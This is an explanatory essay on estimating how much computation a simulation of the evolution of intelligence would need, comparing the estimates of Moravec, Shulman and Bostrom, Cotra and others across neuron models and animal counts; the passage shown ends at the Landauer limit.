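# How much computation would it take to simulate the evolution of intelligence?

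## What the estimate is for, and three quantities it can mean

Several philosophers and computer scientists have asked how much computation it would take to repeat the evolution of human intelligence on computers, with simulated creatures that vary, compete and reproduce until some of them think about as well as people do. The answer bears on whether people could build human-level artificial intelligence (AI), and how much computation they would need. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, so simulating it looks like a method that should work, given enough computing power. If it does work, the computation it requires is an upper limit on what people need to build human-level AI. Published estimates of that computation differ by many factors of ten, partly because of ignorance about brains and ancient animals, and partly because authors use the same name for different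 quantities.

### The argument from evolution

The estimate grew out of an older argument that engineers can produce intelligence because evolution did. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He observed that intelligent animals occur in two major branches of the animal kingdom, the vertebrates and the molluscs, whose common ancestor was something like a hydra with a primitive net of nerve cells. Octopuses have large brains and image-forming eyes that evolved separately from ours. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus, after many failures, pulls the cork out of a submerged fishbowl and eats the lobster inside. He reasoned that if blind variation reached intelligence by several separate routes, engineers should be able to reach it quickly. He compared this to aviation, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air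 flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

He also explained how evolution could manage the search. The number of designs to try grows exponentially with the number of parts, unless the parts are assembled in stages. With thirty parts and two options for each, an exhaustive search covers about a billion designs (2^30). Three stages of ten parts need only about 3,000 trials (3 × 2^10), though the result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design. Evolution built in stages, from atoms through proteins, cells and organs to animals. Moravec thought engineers lacked computing power. He estimated that intelligent nervous systems were a million times more powerful than the computers of 1976, and thought the gap might close in a decade. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, added that the capacity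 of computers had been growing about ten million times faster than the capacity of nervous systems grew during human evolution.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note filed under the initials JMC (presumably the AI pioneer John McCarthy), raised doubts about the 1976 essay within three weeks. JMC saw no guarantee that the ideas then current would yield human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times more powerful. JMC also remarked that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution", which gives engineers an advantage, since some good designs may never have been open to animals. Evolution apparently spent most of its two billion years at lower levels, perhaps on single cells that had not yet evolved sex, so anyone estimating the computation needed to evolve intelligence has to decide how much of that time to count.

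In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues from two premises that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if it did, we can produce AI before long, meaning within centuries. He concludes that AI will arrive in that time unless a disaster, a lack of interest or active prevention stops it. The second premise rests on the idea that evolution works without forethought, so people, who have some, should be faster. Chalmers considers the objections that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate artificially. He replies by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who believes in extraordinary luck must deny that evolution produced intelligence in that way. This does less to answer the objection about complex history, because an entirely mechanical process can still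 be too long for anyone to copy. Whether this one is too long depends on quantities that the argument leaves out.

Chalmers does not need those quantities, because his argument leaves the method open. Artificial evolution, in which a population of AIs changes through variation and selection, is one route he considers, beside brain emulation, machine learning and direct programming, and he thinks the main bottleneck is software rather than hardware. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, therefore split the evolutionary argument in two. On one version, evolution's success shows that the problem is not extremely hard, and engineers will solve it somehow. This relies on a confidence in engineers that has to come from outside the evolutionary evidence, and a reader with enough of that confidence has no use for the evidence. The other version commits itself to a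 method, and goes as follows:

1. Human intelligence came about through evolution.
2. If it came about in that way, then getting to it is a "non-hard" task for evolution.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, the cumulative optimization power that natural selection exerted in our evolutionary past.
4. So, before long, we will be able to produce systems with human-level intelligence by running evolutionary algorithms.

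Almost no one in this debate disputes the opening premise. "Non-hard" means that a path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life would also get intelligence. If Earth was instead a rare exception, a simulation might have to run through vast numbers of planets before it succeeded. Nobody can assess the premise about computers without a number, because it compares the operations needed to match natural selection with the operations that future machines can perform. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, a short reference entry, mentions arguments that the required computation is well within the range of future machines. Shulman and Bostrom found the opposite for a straightforward simulation, which they estimated would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second for a year. That would stay out of reach even after another century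 of Moore's law, the historical trend of exponential growth in computing power. On their account, whether the argument succeeds depends on how much computation a cleverer search can save. The saving could perhaps be as large as a factor of 10^30, but they did not try to estimate it precisely.

### Operations, rates and a small example

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the rate. The total is the rate multiplied by the running time. The K computer, the most powerful supercomputer when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, performed about 10^16 FLOP/s. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the K computer could perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. For comparison, training the language model GPT-3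 took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Older papers write "FLOPS" for the rate and some newer ones write "FLOPs" for the total. Confusing the two for a year-long run produces an error of a factor of thirty million. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^44 is thirteen orders of magnitude above 10^31, or ten trillion times as large.

An evolutionary algorithm (older texts say "genetic algorithm") is a search method that keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one with a procedure called the fitness function, discards the worst and refills the population with altered copies of the best. Suppose the population has 100 candidates, and each is a small neural network, a program governed by 10,000 adjustable numbers called parameters, which steers a simulated animal towards food. In a simple network, each parameter takes part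 in roughly one multiplication and one addition whenever the network runs (Cotra 2020, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*), so one decision by the animal takes about 20,000 FLOP. If the fitness function counts the food each animal finds over 1,000 decisions, one evaluation takes 2 × 10^7 FLOP. Over 1,000 generations, the algorithm performs 100,000 evaluations and uses 2 × 10^12 FLOP. A machine running at 10^12 FLOP/s would finish in two seconds.

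Almost all of this computation goes to the fitness function, which Shulman and Bostrom say is typically the most computationally demanding component of such algorithms. Copying and altering the networks adds very little. But the animal also needs a body and a place to look for food, which the example has so far left out. Suppose that simulating these takes 10^9 FLOP per evaluation. The total rises to about 10^14 FLOP, and the networks account for 2% of it. Two authors could therefore describe the same experiment, make no arithmetical mistake, and report totals that differ by a factor of fifty, depending on whether they count the body and environment.

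### What the living did, what a replay costs, what an engineer needs

"The computation of evolution" can mean at least three things. Historical computation is the computation that living things performed. Replay computation is what digital machines would have to perform to simulate that history. Shortcut computation is what an engineer would need to evolve intelligence while skipping whatever turns out to be unnecessary.

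A single fruit fly shows how the three quantities differ. Shulman and Bostrom put its neuron count at 10^5 and list how much computation different neuron models require. The figures below combine their numbers with an assumed lifespan of thirty days.

| Quantity | Assumption for one fruit fly | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Historical computation | Very abstract models capture all the useful work of its neurons | 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^12 FLOP |
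| Replay cost, brain only | Detailed models of every neuron, run for the whole life | 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Shortcut cost, brain only | Simple models of every neuron, run for a test of 100 seconds | 10^10 FLOP |

The historical figure is the hardest to define. Neurons don't perform floating-point operations, so expressing their work in FLOP requires a conversion rule. One rule is to use the model that reproduces what the neurons achieve with the least computation. Models that treat whole systems of neurons at once can run on something like 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron, and the table uses that range. Nobody knows whether such models would miss something that matters to the fly.

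The amount of computation a replay needs depends on the level of detail the programmer chooses. The simplest models of individual neurons use about 1,000 FLOP/s each. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which realistically reproduces the electrical behaviour of the cell membrane, uses 1.2 million, and models that divide each cell into many compartments need three to four orders of magnitude more. The fly's own neurons do the same work whichever model is used. A full replay would also have to simulate the fly's wings, the air and the fruit it feeds on, none of which the living fly had to compute.

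Moravec had met the same difficulty when he compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, a computer of the time. He estimated that the visual system applies 10,000 simple operations per second to images of a million pixels. A PDP-10 running tightly written code would have needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so matching the visual system would have taken 1.6 million of these computers. It would have taken 10 to 100 times as many if they were programmed in Lisp, a more convenient but slower language, and far fewer if their components were rewired for this one purpose. Moravec's figure therefore depends on how the computer is programmed as well as on the visual system, and only the visual system evolved.

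He then cut the 1.6 million to 100,000, reasoning that a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. JMC thought a reduction by a factor of 16 too small. They were already disagreeing about how much computation shortcuts could save. An engineer who breeds artificial flies needs to know only which of two brains is better, and Shulman and Bostrom find it plausible that an adequate test would take far fewer operations than simulating everything the brain does in a lifetime. The engineer can also skip parts of evolution. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to evolve the molecules that supply cells with energy. A sceptic can reply that short tests in bare surroundings would not select for general intelligence, and that the virtual world must closely resemble the one in which our ancestors evolved. To the extent that the sceptic is right, the computation needed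 with shortcuts is closer to the amount needed to replay evolution in full.

Published estimates sometimes mix these quantities. Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. According to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, one of her hypotheses, the evolution anchor, equates the computation needed to train such a system with all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. It uses historical computation as a guess at what an engineer will need. Epoch AI notes that there is no single obvious way to interpret how much computation "trained" the human brain. Shulman and Bostrom multiply a number of neurons by the computation needed to simulate each one, so their range is for the computation a replay would need,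 but only for nervous systems.

### When a figure is an upper bound

An amount of computation is an upper bound on what building AI requires if the most efficient method needs no more than that. Simulating evolution seems to give such a bound, because if one method is sure to succeed with an amount C, the most efficient method needs C or less. This reasoning holds if the simulation produces intelligence and C includes all the computation the simulation requires.

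An estimate of historical computation can be large and still fail the condition about completeness. In the table, the fly's own computation is at least five orders of magnitude less than a detailed replay of its brain would require, so an engineer who planned for the smaller figure could not run the replay. A historical figure may still exceed what AI will need, but the inference from a known method no longer supports that claim. The support has to come from evidence about how much of the replay an engineer can leave out.

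Bounds have uses that best guesses lack. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends Cotra's method on this ground, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of it. If AI turns out to need far less computation than an upper bound allows, the bound is still valid but less informative. A figure that is too low, however, can make the bound invalid.

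This report calls an estimate "optimistic" if it is too low for the quantity its author claims to measure. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that Cotra's upper bound is optimistic in this sense, saying it "may be vastly understated". Astral Codex Ten criticises Cotra's forecast, centred on the 2050s, as too late to still seem plausible. Both judgements can be correct, because replaying evolution could take more computation than Cotra estimated while building AI takes far less. Proof that a realistic ancient ocean takes a lot of computation to simulate would raise the estimate for replaying evolution, but it would raise the estimate for building AI only if AI had to evolve in such an ocean.

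## Counting the work of neurons over evolutionary time

The two best-known estimates both multiply the number of neurons alive at any one moment by the computation needed per neuron per second and the time since neurons first evolved. Shulman and Bostrom published the computation per second needed to finish the simulation in one year, while Cotra published the total computation. They also took different animals as typical, so readers need to convert the figures before comparing them.

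### Insects and their neurons

The number of creatures is a poor guide to how much computation it would take to simulate the evolution of intelligence. To score a candidate for intelligence, a fitness function plausibly has to let its brain develop, learn and act, and this takes more computation the more neurons the brain has. Prokaryotes (single-celled organisms without a nucleus, such as bacteria) have no neurons, so they add nothing to an estimate based on neurons, although Shulman and Bostrom list 4 to 6 × 10^30 of them alive today, compared with 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people. Shulman and Bostrom also cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth.

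Counting only the work of neurons also leaves out evolution before the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. One can argue that this is justified because the key insights for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems. Baum, however, argued that some developments relevant to AI came earlier, in the organisation of the genome itself, which provided a useful way to represent the designs that evolution varied. If he is right, programmers who start a simulation with the first neurons have to supply those earlier developments themselves.

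Shulman and Bostrom base their estimate of the number of neurons on insects, which dominate the biomass of land animals. Ants alone may account for 15–20% of that biomass. Their figure of 10^19 insects comes from a 1952 publication. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, they assume every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which gives 10^24 neurons in total. They then multiply by ten to account for copepods (tiny crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, and arrive at 10^25.

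Before agriculture, human brains accounted for less than a ten-millionth of this total. There were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, or fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether. A replay of evolution that simulated every neuron in the same detail would therefore use almost all its computation on other animals.

The 10^25 figure is rough. The factor of ten for other animals has no derivation, and the fruit fly's 100,000 neurons is a high count for a typical insect if most have a few thousand. It may be less high as an average, which is what the total depends on, because a minority of large-brained insects can pull the average up. If one insect in ten had an ant's brain, with 250,000 neurons, the average would be at least 25,000, however small the other brains were. Insects would have 3 × 10^22 neurons in all with an average of 3,000, 2.5 × 10^23 with 25,000, and 10^24 with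 100,000.

### What it costs to simulate a neuron

The computation needed to simulate one neuron depends on how much of the neuron the programmer wants to represent. A neuron receives signals from other cells through junctions called synapses, and these signals change the voltage across its outer membrane. In many neurons, a large enough change sets off a brief electrical pulse called a spike, which travels on to other cells.

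The most abstract models use a few variables to describe the average activity of a whole group of neurons, without simulating each one. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that these models need two to three orders of magnitude less computation than the simplest models of single neurons, so the group models need 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

A simple model of a single neuron keeps track of little more than its voltage. A standard example is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

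τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

Here V is the voltage, I is the incoming current, R is the resistance of the membrane, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. The 1,000 FLOP/s allowed for such a model is one operation per simulated millisecond, which is enough to update one variable every few milliseconds.

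The Hodgkin-Huxley model also represents how the spike comes about. The membrane contains channels that let sodium and potassium ions through, and the channels open and close as the voltage changes:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the capacitance of the membrane, the charge it stores per volt. The last three terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a general leak current. The g's are the largest conductances, and the E's are the voltages at which each current would stop. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels' gates are open, and each follows its own equation, with rates that depend on V. The program must therefore solve four linked equations in very small time steps, which raises the computation needed to 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s.

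Even this model treats the cell as a single point with one voltage. Real neurons have long branches, and a signal arriving at the tip of one branch may fade or combine with others before it reaches the cell body. Multicompartment models divide the cell into many short segments, each with its own equations and an electrical connection to its neighbours. This increases the computation by another three to four orders of magnitude.

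With 10^25 neurons and a billion years of evolution, the four kinds of model give these results:

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Rate needed to finish in one year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 FLOP |
| Simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^47 FLOP |
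| Multicompartment | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10^43 to 10^44 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP |

Simulating 10^25 neurons in real time with the simple model, at 10^3 FLOP/s per neuron, takes 10^28 FLOP/s. Simulating a billion years in one year means running a billion times faster, which takes 10^37 FLOP/s.

The table varies only the neuron model, so the spread of ten orders of magnitude comes entirely from that choice. It doesn't allow for errors in the number of insects or the age of nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom describe their range as pertaining to the "neural computations that have been performed in our evolutionary past", but it measures the computation needed to simulate those neurons, not the computation the neurons performed.

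### A missing factor of a thousand

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches the most detailed model in the table, but the lower end is a thousand times smaller than the figure for their model that needs the least computation. At 1 FLOP/s per neuron, that model requires 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP/s. They do not explain the difference in the passage that derives the range, and Bostrom repeated the same inputs and range in a book two years later, again without explaining it.

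Either of two mistakes would produce this result. The authors may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for abstract models twice, going from 10^37 to 10^34 and then to 10^31. Or they may have calculated the lower figure with a thousand neurons per insect and no allowance for other animals, which gives 10^22 neurons instead of 10^25. Their remark that most insects have small brains would fit the second explanation, but the text explicitly gives the range for 10^25 neurons. Both explanations are guesses, but with the stated inputs the range should start at 10^34.

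The correction matters most to readers who hope the cheapest version might be affordable. In a comment on Grace's post *Superintelligence reading group 3*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano read Bostrom's estimate as 10^30 to 10^40 "FLOPSyears", meaning a rate sustained for a year. He has the unit right, but both ends are lower than the printed ones. He supposed that success would be worth about $500 billion, which would pay for some 10,000 very large supercomputers, or about 10^20 FLOP/s, for a year. That left a gap of 10 to 20 orders of magnitude, and he expected 35 years of hardware progress to close five of them if progress did not slow. With a lower end of 10^34, the smallest gap is 14 orders of magnitude, and the extra four would take another 28 years at the pace he assumed.

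### Cotra's nematodes

Cotra's evolution anchor starts the search from something very primitive, such as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. She estimates the total computation done by all animal brains since then by multiplying how long the process lasted by how much computation was going on at a typical moment.

To estimate the duration, she reasons that virtually all animals have neurons, so nervous systems probably emerged around when animals diverged from other eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. According to timetree.org, which estimates when groups of organisms diverged, this happened about 6 × 10^8 years ago, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.

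For the computation at a typical moment, she uses nematodes, a phylum of small worms. Estimates of their number run from 10^20 to 10^22, and she takes 10^21. She assumes that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. A footnote to this number says that *C. elegans*, the nematode that biologists know best, has about 7,500 synapses, which suggests a rule of roughly one operation per synapse per second. The rest is multiplication:

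10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra uses the nematode to represent the average ancestor because she concludes that this ancestor was tiny and performed very few FLOP/s. Today, seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is close to the nematodes' 10^25, so the animals with the smallest brains and the animals with the largest contribute similar amounts. But for most of evolutionary history there were far fewer humans or none, while the population of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same.

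"Ancestor" is a loose word here, because 10^21 is the population of a whole phylum, and most of the animals alive at any moment in the distant past have no living human descendants. It is still the right kind of number for this purpose. Selection eliminates most variants, and a simulation has to run the brains of those animals too in order to determine which ones fail.

A weakness of the argument is that it compares only the two ends of the scale and leaves out the animals in between. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere objects that Cotra ignores the animals' surroundings, but he accepts her comparison of small and large brains as plausible on its face, adding that he has not looked at the literature. Insects provide a quick check. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 10,000 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, 10^19 insects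 with the brains of fruit flies would perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s, three times as much as all the nematodes. If they averaged 3,000 neurons each, they would perform only 10^24 FLOP/s, a tenth as much as the nematodes. Counting only nematodes therefore gives a fair estimate for the whole animal kingdom if most insects have very small brains, and otherwise makes the total too low by a modest factor. Using all 10^25 neurons of the insect-based count in Cotra's calculation would raise her answer to about 3 × 10^42 FLOP.

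### The two estimates in the same units

Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP is a total, while the range from 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s is a rate sustained for a year, so the two can't be compared directly. Spread over one year, Cotra's total is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s, which is a few hundred times the printed lower end of the range and about a third of the corrected lower end.

The next table compares her calculation with the insect-based count that uses the simple model of a single neuron, an intermediate choice among the models above.

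| | Insect-based count, simple neuron model | Nematode-based count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at once | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 | about 30 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 1,000 | 33 | about 30 |
| FLOP/s at the speed of real life | 10^28 | 10^25 | 1,000 |
| Duration in seconds | 3 × 10^16 | 10^16 | about 3 |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10^44 | 10^41 | about 3,000 |

The two estimates nearly agree if we use the most abstract neuron model instead of the simple one. At 1 FLOP/s each, 10^25 neurons perform 10^25 FLOP/s, the same as Cotra's figure for the nematodes, so only the factor of three for the duration remains. This agreement is partly luck, because the insect-based count has thirty times as many neurons as Cotra's nematode count, and the abstract model assumes about a thirtieth as much computation for each. Since the estimates disagree about both inputs, their similar results are weak evidence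 that either is right.

The difference in work per neuron is partly biological. A neuron in *C. elegans* has about 25 synapses on average, while the human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or at least a thousand per neuron. A rule based on synapses therefore assigns far more computation to a human neuron than to a worm's. Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain, for example, comes to about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, three hundred times her implied figure for the worm. Shulman and Bostrom's flat rate of 1,000 falls between the two. They mention that humans have a high number of synapses per neuron but don't use it in their calculation. Leaving it out hardly affects the total, because so few of the neurons counted are human.

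### How far each input could move the total

The age of nervous systems is the best known of the inputs, and the figures used for it differ by less than a factor of two. Shulman and Bostrom report that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which already had a primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Cotra uses 600 million years, from timetree.org. The other estimate uses a billion years, described there as longer than nervous systems as we know them have existed.

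Errors in converting years to seconds have caused about as much trouble as the fossil evidence. Cotra starts from 600 million years, multiplies by 10^16 seconds, which is only about 320 million years, and then describes the result as covering "~1 billion years". *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) also equates a billion years with 10^16 seconds, when it is about 3 × 10^16. Using Cotra's starting figure of 600 million years would give 1.9 × 10^41 FLOP, which still rounds to 10^41.

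Population counts are less certain. Estimates for nematodes range from 10^20 to 10^22, which could change the total by a factor of ten in either direction. The figure for insects comes from an old source, and the average size of their brains could change the number of insect neurons by a factor of thirty or more. Both estimates also apply a present-day population to all of the past. Insects have existed for less than half of the billion years that Shulman and Bostrom simulate, so other animals would have had to supply the neurons before that. Cotra thinks the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed similar, but she gives no evidence for the earliest period, when it would be hardest to find. She says she has not investigated these inputs thoroughly and expects that more research could easily improve them.

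The next input is the computation a brain performs. For the human brain, much of the discussion relies on a report by Joe Carlsmith, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). One of his methods, the mechanistic method, estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to match what the brain can do. It gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Cotra reports from the same work that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each of which passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times per second. That makes roughly 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second, and allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives the same range.

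Carlsmith also uses a functional method, which estimates the computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. He gives this method less weight because nobody knows what computation would fully replicate that part's job, or whether the part is like the rest of the brain. He takes the results for the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 is not much too low, although some estimates based on neural network models of cells in the retina are higher.

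Changing the figure for humans has almost no direct effect on the evolutionary total. A prehistoric population of ten million people at 10^15 FLOP/s each would perform 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what the nematodes do. Even at 10^17 FLOP/s each, it would perform only a tenth as much as the nematodes. The indirect effect is larger, because the method used to estimate the human figure also has to be applied to nematodes. With 7,500 synapses, 0.1 to 2 signals per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, a nematode performs between 750 and 1.5 million FLOP/s. Cotra's figure of 10,000 is well inside this range, which gives an evolutionary total of about 10^40 to 10^43 FLOP. The calculation uses human signalling rates, which may not hold for nematodes, so it shows only that her assumption is reasonable.

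Other figures for the human brain are far higher. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists three from a 2008 study of brain emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom, which was also the source of Shulman and Bostrom's neuron models. Simulating a human brain as a network of spiking neurons would take 10^18 FLOP/s. Simulating its electrophysiology, the detailed electrical behaviour of its cells, would take 10^22, and including its metabolome, the small molecules involved in its chemistry, would take 10^25. These figures are compatible with Carlsmith's because he estimates the computation needed to match the brain's abilities, while the study estimates the computation needed to copy the brain at a chosen level of detail.

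Dividing the three levels by 10^11 neurons gives about 10^7, 10^11 and 10^14 FLOP/s per neuron. If simulating an insect neuron took as much computation as simulating a human one, replaying a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10^41, 10^45 or 10^48 FLOP/s. Insect neurons probably take less, because they are smaller and have fewer synapses. Still, the highest estimate is ten thousand times the top of the published range, so a detailed replay of nervous systems could require more than 10^44 FLOP/s.

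*Structural estimates of human computation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a less reliable estimate of between 10^18 and 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s for the human brain. One of its calculations assumes that brains need about as many elementary logical operations per FLOP as Nvidia's V100 chip does, so it divides a count of the brain's operations by 200,000, the number of transistors the chip has for each FLOP/s. Nothing in biology supports that assumption, so Carlsmith's range deserves more weight.

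Taken one at a time, the inputs could change the total by these factors:

| Input | Range | Factor between low and high |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the first nervous systems | 560 million to 1 billion years | 2 |
| Average neurons per insect | 3,000 to 100,000 | 30 |
| Number of nematodes | 10^20 to 10^22 | 100 |
| FLOP/s per nematode, from synapses | 750 to 1.5 million | 2,000 |
| FLOP/s per neuron, from group models to multicompartment models | 1 to 12 billion | 10^10 |

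The level of detail in the simulation affects the answer more than everything else. If all the biological inputs above it in the table were wrong in the same direction, they would move the answer by about seven orders of magnitude, and no single estimate depends on all of them. Better counts of worms and insects would do little to narrow the range. Knowing which features of neurons are necessary for evolution to produce intelligence would help much more.

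Carlsmith points out that it is easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that it is necessary, and this applies to evolution too. He also finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones, which is a reason to expect models that need little computation to be enough. But he is asking what a finished brain needs to perform its tasks, and evolution could not necessarily have built a brain from a model that can imitate a finished one. Nobody has evolved general intelligence with any of the models in the list, so nobody has shown that any of them is enough.

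A defensible best guess is a total near 10^41 or 10^42 FLOP. An upper bound must use a neuron model that would certainly work. Hodgkin-Huxley requires the least computation of the models here that realistically reproduce a neuron's electrical behaviour. Using it to simulate 10^25 neurons for a billion years would take 4 × 10^47 FLOP, about four million times Cotra's figure.

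## Counting all of life: energy limits and molecular simulation

An estimate that counts only neurons leaves out the information processing that living things do outside their nervous systems. The bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes that digest milk sugar only when milk sugar is present and glucose, an easier food, is absent, so its genes in effect apply a simple logical test. Swimming bacteria compare the food around them now with the food around them a few seconds ago. In animals, genes that switch one another on and off turn a single egg into a body with a brain. The immune system has a kind of evolution, in which cells that make antibodies mutate and those whose antibodies bind best to an invader multiply.

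Some authors have tried to include the rest of life by estimating how much computation Earth's energy supply could have supported. The blogger Meanderingmoose instead estimated how much computation it would take to simulate living things atom by atom. The published estimates range from 2 × 10^40 to 10^60 FLOP, and arithmetic mistakes explain part of the spread.

### What a count of neurons omits

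Most of the history of life came before neurons. Prokaryotes evolved at least 3 billion years before plants and animals, according to *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015). Baum claims that evolution made progress relevant to AI in this period by organising the genome. For example, if one gene controls the growth of a whole limb, a single mutation can lengthen the limb while keeping its bones, muscles and nerves in proportion. In a badly organised genome, the same change would take many mutations at once.

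Including the 3 billion years before animals would extend the period from one billion years to four, which would only multiply the total by four. The number of things to count at each moment affects the total far more.

Meanderingmoose argues in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* that neural computation has no "privileged position" in evolution, so a full count has to include every organism and its surroundings. When an animal learns, signals between its neurons change its brain, so it makes sense to count those signals as the computation involved in learning. Natural selection, however, changes DNA, and what an animal learns does not alter the genes it passes on. Its neurons influence later generations only by affecting how well it survives and reproduces, as do its heart, its gut and the weather.

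This shows that hearts matter to natural selection, but not that a simulation has to model them in detail. A heart affects survival mainly through a few quantities, such as how much blood it pumps, and a program could track these with a handful of operations. A brain is much harder to summarise, because an animal's next action can depend on the state of a large part of its brain. Neurons may therefore account for most of the computation in a well-designed simulation, even though selection acts on them as it does on any other cells.

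Landenmark and colleagues estimate that about 5 × 10^30 cells are alive today, nearly all of them prokaryotes, and that animals have about 1.3 × 10^26 cells. The insect-based count in the previous section was 10^25 neurons, which gave a total of 3 × 10^44 FLOP at the simple model's rate of 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. If every animal cell took as much computation as a neuron, the total would rise about thirteenfold. Including the prokaryotes at the same rate would bring it to about 10^50 FLOP, 500,000 times the original total.

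### How fast the biosphere reads its DNA

Landenmark and colleagues also estimated how much DNA all these cells contain. For each group of organisms, they multiplied the number of cells by the average genome size. The total was (5.3 ± 3.6) × 10^31 megabases, or about 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs. Plants and prokaryotes hold nearly all of it, and animals less than 1%. Cruder estimates, based on the DNA in soil and water and on the carbon in living things, were of the same order of magnitude.

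They counted every copy of a genome separately, even in clones, because each organism interacts with its own surroundings. This suits an estimate of the computation a replay would need. A computer could store one copy of a genome shared by a billion bacteria, but it would still have to simulate each bacterium.

"An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere" converts DNA into a processing speed using transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA, which is the first step in using a gene. RNA polymerase, the molecule that does the copying, typically moves along the DNA at 18 to 42 bases per second. At 30 bases per second, with all the world's DNA being transcribed at once, the total is about 10^39 "nucleotide operations per second". The paper stresses that nobody knows what fraction of this DNA cells are transcribing at any moment. In well-fed *E. coli* it is about a quarter of the genes, and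 in nature probably much less. The paper's main claim is only that the speed exceeds 10^24 operations per second, fifteen orders of magnitude below 10^39.

The higher figure is physically impossible. It comes from multiplying the speed of one polymerase, thirty bases per second, by the number of bases, which assumes that a separate polymerase is working on every base. Each polymerase covers dozens of bases, so that many would not fit. There is also too little energy available. Adding a base to a strand of RNA uses roughly 10^-19 joules, so 10^39 bases per second would take 10^20 watts, and Earth absorbs only about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If living things captured a thousandth of that and used all of it for transcription, they could copy about 10^33 bases per second.

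Even that can't be compared directly with the 10^25 FLOP/s that Cotra assigned to the world's nematodes, because copying a base is a far simpler operation than multiplying two numbers, and much transcription only replaces RNA that the cell has broken down. But the energy check is still useful, because it sets a limit without requiring anyone to know what each cell is doing.

### The Landauer limit and Erdil's bound

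The Landauer limit is the least energy that erasing one bit of information can take:

E = k T ln 2

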